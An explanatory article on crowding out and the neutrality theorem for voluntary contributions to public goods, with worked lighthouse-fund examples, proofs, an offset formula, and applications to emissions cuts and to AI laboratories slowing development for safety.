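# Crowding out and neutrality of unilateral contributions to public goods

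## What a public good is and what crowding out measures

In the economics of public goods, crowding out is the fall in what some people give to a shared good when somebody else gives more. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid, and one person's use leaves no less for others. The usual example is a lighthouse beam. A captain who never paid for the lamp can still steer by it, and the next ship sees it just as well. (Real lighthouses fit imperfectly, since British ports once charged ships for them, but the one in the example below charges nobody.) A clean lake and protection from a danger that threatens everyone are also public goods.

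If a gift to a public good leads others to give less, the giver still pays the full amount, but total funding rises by less than that. Economists first worked this out for charities and public services, but the model also applies elsewhere. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), a review of the literature that grew out of a 1986 theorem, lists applications to military alliances, global environmental problems and open-source software. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence when one developer or country slows down for safety, because its rivals may speed up and cancel the benefit.

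### A lighthouse fund

Suppose two shipowners, A and B, have $90 each and pay yearly subscriptions towards a light. A contribution is whatever an owner puts into the fund out of his own money. Suppose also that each owner values the light and his private spending equally, so that he gives until the fund holds as much as he has left for himself. (This is the equal-weights case of a worked example by Lancaster (1996), in *Mixing Government with Voluntaryism*.)

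If B gives nothing, A gives $45 and keeps $45. That is A's best response, meaning the best choice for him given what B does. If B gives $30, A's best response drops to $30, because the fund then holds $60 and he has $60 left. Suppose the two take turns, and each can see how much is in the fund. A gives $45, and B gives $22.50. The next year A cuts back to $33.75, B goes up to about $28, and the adjustments shrink until both give $30. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only his own contribution.

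The $60 fund is too small by the owners' own preferences. If each gave $45, they would share a $90 light, keep $45 each, and both be better off. Neither gives $45 on his own because, as Lancaster explains, each counts only the light's value to himself and ignores its value to the other.

A third owner with only $40 would see the $60 already in the fund and give nothing. Lancaster says that such a person is not dodging a duty but sees no need for more of the good. Economists call him a non-contributor, and he matters later because he has nothing to withdraw.

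### Three events that share one name

Writers use "crowding out" for at least three different events, and it is easy to apply a result about one to another for which it doesn't hold.

An *income transfer* moves money from one contributor to another. If $10 moves from A to B, A has $80 and cuts his gift to $20, while B has $100 and raises his to $40. The fund still holds $60. As Faias and colleagues remark, it is no surprise that the gainer gives more and the loser less. More surprisingly, the two changes cancel exactly, and this holds for owners with other tastes too, so long as the same people remain contributors. Economists call this result neutrality.

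In *tax-financed provision*, a government taxes the contributors and supplies the good itself. If it takes $10 from each of the two owners and puts the $20 into the fund, each owner cuts his gift from $30 to $20, and the fund still holds $60. MIT OpenCourseWare's graduate lecture notes *Public Goods* treat this case separately from income transfers and find that gifts fall by the full amount of the tax when contributors pay the entire tax and all of them keep giving.

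A *unilateral contribution* is an extra contribution that one party makes at its own cost, without any promise from the others. Suppose A commits to giving $40 whatever B does. B's best response is now $25, and the fund rises to $65. B's reduced gift offsets only part of A's extra contribution.

The outcomes differ because of who pays. After the tax, each owner is $10 poorer and has $10 of his own money already in the fund, so he can return to exactly the position he had chosen by giving $10 less. When A privately resolves to give more, B gets a brighter light for free, and he takes some of this windfall as light and some as private spending. Neutrality is therefore a result about moving contributors' money around, and it does not imply that a lone giver's sacrifice is futile.

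Most of the data concern tax-financed provision. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* reviews studies comparing public spending with private gifts of money and time. The meta-analysis *Government support and charitable donations* pools estimates of the same relationship, and *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, reviews the literature on how far changes in government funding lead to changes in donations. These data are imperfect even as tests of neutrality, because the taxes behind a grant to a hospice fall on many people who never gave to that hospice. Lancaster shows that taxing non-contributors raises the supply of the good, but by less than the tax. An AI developer that slows down alone is in a different position, because its contribution is unilateral and nobody has taxed its rivals.

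### Why holding back counts as giving

Two towns share a lake. Each could pipe 90 barrels of untreated waste into it every year, and each barrel that a town treats instead costs it money. Treating more barrels makes the water cleaner, which neither town can keep to itself. Treating a barrel is therefore like putting a dollar into the lighthouse fund, because one town pays and both benefit. The towns also face the same temptation as contributors to the fund. If the first town treats ten more barrels, the second may decide that the water is now clean enough and treat fewer of its own.

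Emitting less carbon dioxide fits this pattern, as does keeping fewer missiles where a smaller arsenal makes war less likely for both sides. For AI, restraint means developing more slowly than would best serve a party's own interest. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe that begins at any one laboratory destroys the stakes of all of them, so a laboratory that lowers the hazard also lowers it for its rivals. Like the shipowner, each laboratory counts only its own share, which with three equal laboratories is a third of the hazard that its speed adds.

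The comparison assumes that slower development is safer, which people dispute. Gan distinguishes the danger of deploying a powerful model, which accumulates each month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in capability. Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also lengthens exposure at each level. When Gan sets the yield of safety research to zero in his calibration, slowing only lengthens exposure, and neither competing laboratories nor a joint rule would slow development. Anyone who thinks researchers would learn nothing useful from the extra time therefore has no reason to count restraint as a contribution.

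Restraint also differs from a charitable gift in its effect on rivals. A shipowner who puts another $10 into the fund makes his competitor's voyage safer without losing customers to him, but an AI developer that slows down may lose customers to its rivals. In Gan's model the laboratories also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves the odds of winning it. Three laboratories that arrive at the same time have a one-third chance each. Under his formula, with the sensitivity to timing that he fits, a laboratory that arrives a year after two others has a chance of about 17 per cent, and each rival's chance rises to about 42 per cent. Gan presents these inputs as illustrative, not as estimates, so the figures show only the direction and rough scale of the effect.

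*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a country that holds back alone is exposed to foreign progress, whereas restraint by both countries lowers the risk for each and leaves their relative positions unchanged. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds all competitors at once, therefore removes the private loss that comes from acting alone.

When one laboratory slows down, a rival has two reasons to change its own pace. The shared danger has fallen, which weakens the case for the rival's own caution, and the rival now has a better chance of winning the prize. The second reason has no counterpart in the lighthouse fund, and it need not make the rival speed up. In Gan's model, the direction of the rival's response depends on how large the prize is relative to what a laboratory keeps without winning it.

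### How to read a crowding-out rate

The crowding-out rate is the fall in others' contributions per unit of extra contribution. Suppose A adds $10 to the fund.

| Rate | What the others do, taken together | Change in the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give as before | Up $10 |
| 0.5 | Give $5 less | Up $5 |
| 1 | Give $10 less | None |
| −0.2 | Give $2 more | Up $12 |

Many economists call a rate of 1 perfect or one-for-one crowding out. A rate below 0 is crowding in, meaning that the others contribute more because one party did. A rate above 1 would mean that the extra gift had shrunk the fund.

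One of the first laboratory tests, described in IZA World of Labor, shows how researchers measure the crowding-out rate. Some participants started with $18 and could give any part of it to a partner who had $2. Others started with $15, and their partners had $5, as if $3 had been taxed from the giver and paid to the partner. If people care only about the final split, anyone who would give $4 in the first case should give $1 in the second, and the rate is 1. If gifts do not change, the rate is 0.

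The crowding-out rate adds up everyone's reactions, so small individual responses can be large in total. If ten other owners each cut their gifts by 50 cents after A gives an extra $10, the rate is 0.5. The rate also compares what the others did with what they would have done anyway, which nobody observes directly. For example, a competitor that speeds up the month after a rival pauses may have planned to do so all along.

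Crowding-out rates between 0 and 1 need careful interpretation. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) points out that the rate changes with how much of the good there already is. Many different sets of preferences can also produce the same incomplete rate. A rate of 0.5 from one experiment therefore does not show why people offset half of the contribution, and it may not hold at another scale. About two thirds of the estimates collected in *Government support and charitable donations* are negative correlations between public support and private gifts, but this count does not show how many cents of private giving each public dollar displaced.

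Restraint is also hard to measure in a common unit. If one laboratory delays by six months and another speeds up by three, the crowding-out rate is 0.5 only if a month has the same effect on safety at both, which is unlikely when one is further ahead. A small effect from one developer's restraint also does not prove that rivals offset it. In the version of Gan's model with three equal laboratories, each accounts for a third of the industry's cumulative hazard when all go at the same speed. If one slows and the other two do not react, the crowding-out rate is 0, yet the industry's cumulative hazard falls by only a third as much as it would if the same limit bound all three.

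### What each kind of evidence can answer

Economists can use theory to work out what parties with given aims would do, and which assumption the result depends on. They need experiments to find out whether real people have those aims. In the laboratory, a researcher can decide who gives first, who knows about it and who bears the cost, and so can study a unilateral gift separately from a tax. But the setting is artificial, and according to IZA World of Labor, nobody can be sure how far such behaviour carries over to the outside world.

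Researchers can use data on charities and donors, where real money is given, to estimate something narrower: how much private giving falls when a government pays more. But a charity with a good name attracts both grants and donations, so the two can rise together even if each grant displaces some gifts. States' decisions on defence and emissions are closer to the unilateral case, with large stakes and no government above the states to tax them. However, there are few such cases, and governments change policy for many reasons at once.

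Neither donors nor most charities compete for a prize, so that part of the AI question requires formal models of a race. These models can show when a rival would speed up and when it would ease off, but they rely on numbers that the modeller has largely assumed. The nearest thing to direct observation is how rivals behaved after AI developers' own pauses in 2026. That evidence covers only a few months, and we can't observe what rivals would have done without the pauses.

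## The neutrality theorem and its proof

In *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, Warr (1983) first proved that transfers of income among contributors are neutral, meaning they don't change the total contributed, even if the contributors' tastes differ. Economists had assumed that transferring money from someone who would give 50 cents of an extra dollar to someone who would give 40 cents would shrink the fund a little.

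### The shipowners with $100 each

Each of the two shipowners has $100. An owner keeps x dollars, and the lighthouse fund totals G dollars. If he values the two equally, his satisfaction is ln x + ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. One more dollar adds about 1/x to his satisfaction if he keeps it and about 1/G if he gives it, so he gives until x equals G.

Both owners follow this rule, so each keeps an amount equal to the fund. Their $200 therefore divides into three equal parts, and G is $66.7. Each owner keeps $66.7 and gives $33.3. (As before, both would prefer a larger fund, here $100.)

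If $20 moves from A to B, A has $80 and B has $120. The rule x = G still holds for both owners, and their joint income is still $200, so the fund remains $66.7 and each owner keeps $66.7. A therefore gives $13.3 and B gives $53.3. Compared with before the transfer, A gives $20 less and B gives $20 more, exactly the amounts by which their incomes changed.

### Warr's proof

The general proof works the same way. Warr allows any number of people and private goods, and any prices. With one private good and every price equal to $1, the proof has four steps. Person i has income yᵢ, keeps xᵢ and gives gᵢ.

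1. Each person gives until a dollar kept and a dollar given are worth the same to him. This is the first-order condition, and it involves only xᵢ and G. His income does not appear in it, and neither does his own gift, because he cares about his gift only as part of the total.
2. Solving this condition for xᵢ gives private spending as a function of the total alone, xᵢ = φᵢ(G). For the shipowners this function is simply xᵢ = G. People with other tastes have other functions.
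3. Each person's budget is yᵢ − gᵢ = φᵢ(G). Adding up everyone's budgets gives Y − G = φ₁(G) + φ₂(G) + …, where Y is the sum of all incomes. Individual incomes have dropped out, so a transfer that leaves Y alone leaves G alone.
4. Since G is unchanged, step 2 means that each person's private spending is unchanged too. If his income rises by a dollar and his private spending stays the same, the whole dollar must go into his gift.

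Step 4 is the one-for-one movement in the example. With several private goods, step 1 yields one condition per good and step 2 yields one function per good, but the rest of the proof is the same. Warr adds that prices don't change, because a transfer among contributors doesn't change anyone's demand for any good.

The proof also shows what is wrong with the argument from generosity. Suppose B now cares more about private spending than A does, so that he gives only until x = 1.5G. With $100 each, A gives $42.9 and B gives $14.3, for a fund of $57.1. If the other's gift stayed fixed, A would put 50 cents of an extra dollar into the fund and B would put in 40. By that argument, moving $10 from A to B should shrink the fund by $1.

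But each person also responds to the change in the other's gift. A sees B giving more and cuts back further, while B sees A giving less and gives still more. They stop only when A has cut his gift by $10 and B has raised his by $10. The shares of 50 and 40 cents describe the first round of adjustment and cancel out of the sum in the final outcome.

### Bergstrom, Blume and Varian

Warr's method uses equations that hold only for people who give something. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, allowed for people who give nothing, so they could analyze transfers that turn a contributor into a non-contributor. They showed that the model has exactly one Nash equilibrium, that a small redistribution among contributors does not change the amount of the good, and that a larger one does, because it changes who contributes.

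Their approach is easiest to follow using full income, which is a person's own income plus the value of what the others contribute. If A and B each have $100 and B contributes $33.3, A's full income is $133.3. A in effect chooses how to divide this between private spending and the light, but the fund cannot be smaller than $33.3 because he cannot take B's money out. He chooses a fund of $66.7.

After the $20 transfer, A has $80 and B gives $53.3, so A's full income is again $133.3. The smallest fund A can choose has risen to $53.3, but he can still choose $66.7 as before, and losing other options gives him no reason to change his choice. B's full income is also unchanged. The smallest fund he can choose has fallen, but his new options are all funds of under $33.3. Since B preferred $66.7 to everything nearby, he doesn't want those either, given the ordinary assumption that people prefer a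 mixture of two goods to extremes.

*On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley 1996), a survey that proves these results with diagrams, gives the exact limit on neutrality, which holds as long as nobody loses more income than he was originally giving. In the example, that limit is $33.3.

This argument shows that the old outcome is still an equilibrium after the transfer. To conclude that people end up there, we also need to know that it is the only equilibrium. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian assume that both goods are normal, meaning that a person with a larger full income wants more of each. If the fund is a dollar larger, each contributor's full income must be more than a dollar larger, because he spends part of any increase on himself. The total income needed to support the fund therefore rises with its size, so for a given group of contributors, only one fund size is consistent with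 their total income.

The remaining possibility is a second equilibrium with a different group of contributors, which the 1986 proof dealt with too briefly. In *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1992) report that Richard Hirth and Clive Fraser had independently told them that the theorem was right but the proof was wrong. They described their proof as opaque rather than wrong, and supplied a clearer one.

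The new proof starts from the assumption that there are two equilibria, one with a smaller fund than the other. In the equilibrium with the smaller fund, nobody wants to give more, including those who give in the other equilibrium. Adding up the budgets of those givers shows that the smaller fund must be at least as large as the larger one, so the two are the same size. The size of the fund then determines who contributes.

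Faias and colleagues point out that uniqueness of the equilibrium requires the normality assumption, although neutrality can hold without it. Ley draws a case in which people want less of the public good as they get richer and there are several equilibria. In such a case, a transfer could trigger a jump from one equilibrium to another.

### When a contributor drops out

If $40 moves from A to B instead of $20, A has $60 and B has $140. To keep the old outcome, B would have to raise his gift to $73.3 and A would have to cut his to minus $6.7, which he cannot do. A instead gives nothing and keeps his $60. B splits his $140 evenly, and the fund rises to $70. A does not want to add to it, because he has less for himself than there is in the fund.

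The table sets this beside two taxes that the next part of the section explains.

| Change | A gives | B gives | Government adds | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $33.3 | $33.3 | – | $66.7 |
| $20 moved from A to B | $13.3 | $53.3 | – | $66.7 |
| $40 moved from A to B | $0 | $70 | – | $70 |
| Tax of $10 each, spent on the light | $23.3 | $23.3 | $20 | $66.7 |
| Tax of $40 each, spent on the light | $0 | $0 | $80 | $80 |

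The first $33.3 of a transfer has no effect on the fund. Every dollar after that raises it by 50 cents, because B still divides each extra dollar between himself and the light, but A no longer has a gift to cut.

The limit gets tighter as the group grows. If 99 owners have $100 each and the same tastes, the rule x = G gives a fund of $99, to which each owner contributes $1. Neutrality then covers only transfers that take $1 or less from each loser. According to Faias and colleagues, Andreoni's 1988 work found that only the richest give when there are many potential contributors and their incomes differ. A theorem about transfers among contributors then applies to very few people.

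Within the neutral range, owners with the same tastes keep the same amount for themselves and enjoy the same light, so they are equally well off whether their incomes are $100 and $100 or $80 and $120. Beyond that range, more inequality can raise total welfare. Itaya, de Meza and Myles proved in 1997 that, with identical tastes, taking slightly more from someone who has just stopped giving raises total welfare except in limiting cases that Ley describes (for example, if society cares only about its worst-off member). In the shipowners' case, the sum of the two satisfactions is highest when A has $50 and B has $150. A is worse off there than at $100 each and B is better off, so whether the change is an improvement depends on how one combines their satisfactions.

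### Public provision paid for by taxes

The same reasoning covers tax-financed provision. Warr (1982) found that donors cut their gifts by exactly a dollar for every dollar the state transfers to the people they were helping, until private giving reaches zero (*Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*).

Roberts (1984) derived the result independently in *A Positive Model of Private Charity and Public Transfers*. In his model, two better-off people both care about a poor person's consumption, which makes it a public good for them. When the government taxes these donors and gives the money to the poor person, the donors' resources fall by the same amount as the poor person's rise. These changes cancel, so each donor faces the same choices as before.

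In the lighthouse example, a tax of $10 on each owner leaves A with $90. The fund holds $20 of tax money and B's gift of $23.3, so A's full income is still $133.3. He still wants a fund of $66.7, so he gives $23.3. The result also holds when the taxes are unequal. If the government takes $20 from A and nothing from B, and spends the money on the light, A's gift falls to $13.3, B's stays at $33.3, and the fund is again $66.7.

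Spending A's tax on the light has the same effect as handing the money to B. If the government takes $40 from A for the light, A stops giving and B cuts his gift to $30, so the fund is $70, as it was when B received the $40 himself. In that case B put the $40 towards the light and gave less of his own money.

Full offset stops once someone's tax exceeds what he was giving. A tax of $40 on each owner produces a fund of $80 and no private gifts, and a tax of $50 produces the $100 light that both would prefer. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, argue that this limit matters in practice, because voluntary gifts in a large economy fall far short of the best amount and a government can plainly use taxes to get closer to it. Roberts thinks that governments do go past the limit. He argues that poor people also have political influence,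 so public transfers end up larger than the donors would choose, and private charity to the poor falls to zero.

Both derivations use lump-sum taxes, which take a fixed amount whatever a person does. In *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, Bernheim (1986) extended neutrality to income taxes, which people can partly avoid by working less. In Andreoni and Bergstrom's simplified version, people first decide how much to work and then how much to give. A worker who plans to cut his gift by whatever he pays in tax will end up with the same private spending and the same public good as he would without the tax, so the tax gives him no reason to work less. The result depends on this order, as Bernheim acknowledges, and, as with lump-sum taxes, on nobody paying more tax than he was giving.

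Neutrality can fail for a different reason when gifts are subsidized. Andreoni and Bergstrom compare two ways of refunding part of each gift, and the example here uses a refund of 25 per cent for the shipowners.

Suppose first that the government collects a fixed $10 from each owner, pays the refunds out of that money and puts the rest into the fund. An owner who gives another dollar gets 25 cents back, but the government then has 25 cents less to put in. He pays a net 75 cents for 75 cents' worth of light, the same price as before, and the fund stays at $66.7.

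Suppose instead that the government collects no fixed tax and splits the bill for refunds evenly between the owners. An owner who gives another dollar still gets 25 cents back but pays only half of that in extra tax. A dollar of light now costs him 87.5 cents, and the fund rises to $72.7. Andreoni and Bergstrom prove that under this scheme a higher refund rate always produces more of the public good if both goods are normal. A policy has an effect if it changes what an extra unit costs the giver, as a subsidy partly paid for by others does.

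### What the theorem assumes

Each assumption does a particular job in the proof.

- People care about their own gifts only through the total. If they also enjoyed the act of giving (the warm glow that a later section takes up), a person's own gift would appear in step 1, and private spending would no longer depend on the total alone.
- Everyone whom the transfer or tax touches gives something both before and after it. A non-contributor's spending follows his own income, so his income would not drop out of the sum in step 3.
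- A dollar buys the same amount of the good whoever gives it. Otherwise the gifts in step 3 would not add up to the total, and it would matter whose money went in.
- People know one another's incomes, and so can work out what the others will give. When they don't, neutrality is harder to prove, but Faias and colleagues report that Gradstein, Nitzan and Slutsky found conditions in 1994 under which it still holds.
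- There is one public good.

The theorem does not require the Nash assumption that each contributor takes the others' gifts as fixed. If every contributor instead expects the others to match part of whatever he adds, the fund will be larger than in the Nash equilibrium. Dasgupta and Itaya showed in 1992 that a transfer still leaves the fund unchanged, as long as the expected matching rate is constant.

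### Several public goods

Warr says that his analysis does not extend directly to two or more public goods, because the system would then have more equations than unknowns and, in general, no solution. With one public good, adding together the budgets of all n people removes n − 1 equations and n − 1 unknowns, since only the sum of the gifts matters. With two public goods, it still removes n − 1 equations but removes 2(n − 1) unknowns.

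Suppose that buoys also need funding, that shipowner A values buoys as much as the light, and that shipowner B values the light twice as much as buoys. A will give to both funds only if they are equal in size, and B will give to both only if the light fund is twice the size of the buoy fund. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one owner must be giving to a single fund. Warr's method requires everyone to give to every good, so it doesn't apply unless tastes happen to agree. He notes that the original proof still holds if people give privately to only one of the goods and a government supplies the others, or nobody does.

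Faias and colleagues survey later work that restored much of the result. Transfers among people who give to the same good are neutral, by the original argument. Cornes and Itaya showed in 2010 that transfers between givers to different goods are also neutral, as long as other people's gifts link those givers. Suppose that A gives only to the light, C gives only to buoys, and B gives to both. If $5 moves from A to C, A cuts his gift to the light by $5, B moves $5 of his giving from buoys to the light, and C gives $5 more to buoys, so the total given to each good is unchanged.

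The chain can offset a transfer only up to the amount that its most limited link can shift. B must be giving at least $5 to buoys that he can move to the light fund, and if he gives less, the light fund loses money. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes suggest that people like B, who give to more than one cause, are scarce. When there are many good causes and one person's giving is small relative to each cause's budget, he does the most good by giving it all to the cause where the first dollar helps most. A large transfer between supporters of unrelated causes is therefore unlikely to be neutral, even if Warr's test would hold for each cause by itself.

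Villanacci and Zenginobuz allow for many private goods and for public goods that become costlier to produce as output grows. Transfers among contributors are still neutral in their model. But if non-contributors gain or lose income, they change what they buy, which shifts prices and therefore the contributors' real incomes. A transfer from non-contributors to contributors can then lower the supply of the public good, which cannot happen with a single private good.

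### A theorem that reaches too far

Bernheim and Bagwell (1988), in *Is Everything Neutral?*, followed the chains of linked givers through families. Many economists at the time used Robert Barro's model, in which parents care about their children's welfare and pass money on to them, so a family behaves like one person who lives forever. In that model government debt has no effect, because parents who expect their children to pay the future taxes leave them more money.

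But a child has two parents, who come from different families. In the simplest example in the article's 1986 working paper version, two unrelated people both give money to a descendant they share. The descendant's consumption is a public good for the two of them, just as the light is for the shipowners. If the government takes $20 from one and gives it to the other, the first gives the descendant $20 less, the second gives $20 more, and nobody's consumption changes.

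Marriages connect these small groups to one another, and after enough marriages almost everybody is linked to almost everybody else. Public redistribution would then have no effect, even between strangers. Taxes on work would not discourage work, and market prices would not affect who gets what.

Bernheim and Bagwell thought these conclusions were absurd, and inferred that at least one of two assumptions must be false. The first is that gifts between parents and children occur throughout the population, and the second is that people care only about the results of their giving. The argument doesn't show which is false. If only the first is, neutrality could still be nearly right for a small group of people who all give to the same fund. If the second is, even the two shipowners would not fully offset a tax. In his 1986 article, Bernheim blames the second, calling the implications of caring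 only about the total "untenable", and asks economists to reconsider why people give.

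## What happens when one party alone gives more

When one party alone gives more to a public good, the others usually reduce their own contributions by only part of the increase. People oversimplify the neutrality theorem when they summarize it as saying that the others offset any increase in full.

In the example with $100 each, suppose A commits to giving $43.3 instead of $33.3. B's full income rises from $133.3 to $143.3. He still wants to split it evenly, so he wants a fund of $71.7 instead of $66.7 and gives $28.3. A gives $10 more, B gives $5 less, and the fund grows by $5.

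A pays $10 for $5 worth of extra light and is worse off by his own preferences. B has a brighter light and $5 more to spend. Their combined satisfaction rises, but B gets all of the gain.

The result also depends on A keeping his commitment. If he puts $10 into the fund in January but can give whatever he likes in December, he will count the January money toward his usual gift and give $10 less then, just as he would after a tax. The fund will end the year at $66.7.

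### The offset formula

The propensity to contribute, f, is the share of one more unit of full income that a party would want spent on the public good. For the shipowners, f is one half. With normal goods, f lies between 0 and 1, and it determines how much the others reduce their contributions when party 1 commits to contributing one extra unit.

1. Another contributor, party i, wants the fund to grow by fᵢ for each extra unit of full income. If he is content with a fund that is larger by ΔG, his full income must therefore have risen by ΔG/fᵢ.
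2. His own income is unchanged, so the whole rise comes from other people's gifts. Those have grown by ΔG minus the change in his own gift. Setting this equal to ΔG/fᵢ shows that he has cut his gift by ΔG × (1 − fᵢ)/fᵢ.
3. The fund grows by party 1's extra unit less everyone else's cuts, so ΔG = 1 − ΔG × (the sum over the others of (1 − f)/f).
4. Solving for ΔG gives

   ΔG = 1 / (1 + the sum over the others of (1 − f)/f).

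The crowding-out rate is 1 minus this number. Step 1 uses the relation between full income and the fund that Faias and colleagues use to prove neutrality. The relation holds for every contributor in their proof, but not for party 1 here, because he has committed to giving more than he would otherwise choose.

With one other contributor, the formula reduces to ΔG = f. With n contributors in total, each with f = 1/2, it reduces to ΔG = 1/n. For example, if ten shipowners with f = 1/2 have $100 each, they give about $9.1 each and the fund holds $90.9. If one of them, A, gives $10 more, the other nine each give $1 less. The fund therefore rises by $1, and the others offset 90 per cent of A's extra gift.

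Each of the nine would cut his contribution by $5 if he expected the others to keep giving as before. But if all nine did that, the fund would lose $45, far more than A had added. Each therefore has to allow for the others' cuts, and $1 is the only cut at which nobody wants to change his contribution again.

The table applies the formula to a $10 gift, for different propensities and numbers of contributors (including the giver).

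| Propensity to contribute of each of the others | 2 contributors | 5 contributors | 10 contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Fund up $9.00 | Up $6.92 | Up $5.00 |
| 0.5 | Up $5.00 | Up $2.00 | Up $1.00 |
| 0.1 | Up $1.00 | Up $0.27 | Up $0.12 |

The fund rises in every case. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian 1990) proves this for two parties whenever both goods are normal for them. But the rise can be very small. If someone would put two cents of an extra dollar into a cause (f = 0.02) and is the only other contributor, he withdraws 98 cents for every dollar that someone else adds. Crowding out is therefore incomplete, but the model predicts that it is nearly complete for ordinary donors, who spend a small share of their money on any one cause.

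A single party with a very low f can cause most of the offset. If one of the others has an f of 0.01, his term in the sum is 99, and the fund rises by at most one cent per extra dollar the first party gives, however high everyone else's f is. This holds only while he is still giving enough to reduce his own contribution by the full offset.

### Complete offset and no offset

The offset is complete when f is zero, meaning that a party would not want more of the public good if it became richer. Economists represent this with the utility function x + v(G), where x is private spending and v(G) is the value of the fund. Each dollar of private spending always has the same value.

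Suppose each shipowner's satisfaction is x + 60 ln G, where x is the money he keeps and G is the total in the fund. Another dollar in the fund is worth 60/G to him, so he wants the fund to reach $60 and no more, whatever his income. If A gives $40 instead of $30, B gives $20 instead of $30. B cuts his gift by a dollar for each extra dollar from A until A gives the whole $60. After that, B has nothing left to cut, so each further dollar from A adds a dollar to the fund.

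If tastes differ, the effect of an extra gift depends on whether the keenest party makes it. Suppose B is less keen than A. His satisfaction is x + 40 ln G, so he would stop giving once the fund reached $40. A then pays for the whole $60 light and B gives nothing, which makes him a complete free rider in Varian's terms. If A gives another $10, the fund rises to $70, because B has no gift to reduce. If B gives $10 instead, A cuts his own gift to $50 and the fund stays at $60.

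Non-contributors also reduce the offset when f is above zero. Suppose that A has $250, B has $100, and both value the light and private spending equally. A gives $125, and B gives nothing because the fund already exceeds what he has for himself. If A gives another $10, the fund rises by the full $10. Ley, in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, notes that once a party gives nothing, larger gifts by the other only keep him there. The sum in the formula therefore runs only over people who are still giving. If a thousand people benefit from a light and three pay for it, the relevant n is three. (A cut is different, because a non-contributor may start giving if somebody else gives much less.)

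The crowding-out rate also falls as the gift grows, because nobody can withdraw more than he was giving. Suppose a wealthy outsider who had never contributed gives $200 to the ten shipowners' $90.9 fund. His first $100 raises the fund by only $9.1, because the owners withdraw their entire $90.9. His second $100 raises it by $100. The crowding-out rate is about 0.91 for the first $100 and 0 for the second.

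### A country that cuts emissions alone

In the model's best-known application to governments, *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) asked what happens when one country cuts emissions by more than is in its own interest. Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, describe a version with any number of countries, which works as follows.

1. Each country chooses its own abatement, meaning how much it cuts its emissions. Its benefit depends on the abatement of all countries together, and each further unit brings less benefit than the last. Its cost depends only on its own abatement, and each further unit costs more than the last.
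2. Each country abates until one more unit would cost it as much as the unit is worth to it.
3. Country 1 then starts to act as if every unit of world abatement brought it an extra benefit, h. It therefore abates more.
4. Since the world total is now higher, another unit is worth less to the other countries, and they abate less.
5. The total must still be higher than before. If it were not, another unit would be worth as much to the other countries as it was at first, so they would have no reason to cut back, and country 1's extra abatement would raise the total after all.

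Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, shows that when other countries' total abatement rises by one unit, a country reduces its own by between zero and one unit. If country 1 alone cuts its emissions further, total emissions therefore fall, but by less than country 1's cut.

Sturm and Weimann designed a five-country example for an experiment. In the model's equilibrium, country 1 abates 30 units and each of the other four abates 47, for a total of 218. When h rises from zero to about 64, country 1 abates 40, the others abate 46 each, and the total is 224. The crowding-out rate is 0.4.

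Countries in this model have no income effect, but the offset is incomplete because each further unit of abatement costs more. A country that cuts back drops its most expensive unit first, so dropping the next one saves less. In the shipowners' fund every dollar contributed costs a dollar, so the saving from cutting back does not shrink. The offset formula still holds with b/c in place of (1 − f)/f, where b is how fast a country's benefit from another unit falls and c is how fast its cost of another unit rises. In the five-country example b/c is 1/6 for each of the other four countries, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 4/6) = 0.6.

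Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues derive the same relation for two countries in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, a survey of how countries respond to one another's climate policies. The follower's response is −b/(b + c). They write that a high cost parameter increases free riding, but their formula implies that the follower withdraws less the faster costs rise.

Hoel also found that a unilateral cut certainly raises total welfare if another unit of abatement is worth no more to country 1 than to any other country. By step 2, country 1's last unit of abatement then also costs no more than any other country's, so the cut shifts some abatement to where it costs less, and total abatement rises as well. Sturm and Weimann's example meets this condition. Not counting the extra benefit h, country 1 loses about 1,030 of the experiment's money units, and each of the other four countries gains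 about 1,950.

A country that leads because its citizens care most about the climate would not meet the condition. It would take over abatement that other countries could do more cheaply, and the increase in total abatement would have to make up for the extra cost.

The weakest part of the model is h. Sturm and Weimann suggest that it may reflect altruism or a liking for a cleaner world, and Brandt objects that Hoel leaves it unexplained. A country that knew how the others would respond, and cared only about its own costs and benefits, would not act this way. Hoel also expressly assumed that others would not follow the example, so his model can't show whether they would.

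### Cutting before negotiations

Hoel concluded that an environmental group might be unwise to push its own government into unilateral cuts. This conclusion goes further than the result above, in which emissions still fall, because it depends on what happens if the countries later negotiate.

In a negotiation, each side compares the proposed deal with what it would get if the talks failed. If one country has already committed to large emission cuts whatever happens, failure becomes better for the others, who would enjoy lower emissions at no cost, and worse for that country. The others can therefore insist on doing less. According to Sturm and Weimann, the countries then agree on a smaller reduction than they would have without the early cut. Brandt and Zagonari (1998, *International Pollution Problems*) say only that emissions might rise.

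The shipowners can show why the result could go either way, though the example is not Hoel's. In one pair from the previous section, B cares less about the light and gives only until his private spending is 1.5 times the fund. Without a deal, their fund holds $57.1. If they negotiate and choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over no deal (a standard rule in bargaining theory), they agree on a fund of about $88.4.

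Suppose A announces before the talks that he will give $10 more than usual if they fail. Without a deal, B would then have a fund of $61.1 and $91.7 for himself, so he needs better terms than before to agree. Compared with the old deal, A gives about $5.50 more, B gives about $6.60 less, and the fund is about $1.10 smaller. The fund shrinks because the new deal leaves more money with B, who wants less light than A does. If B had made the early commitment instead, the agreed fund would have been larger.

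The loss is small compared with the gain from reaching a deal, and if the talks fail, A's commitment has raised the fund by $4. So whether an early cut is a mistake depends on how likely a deal is and whether the country that cuts early is also the one that cares most.

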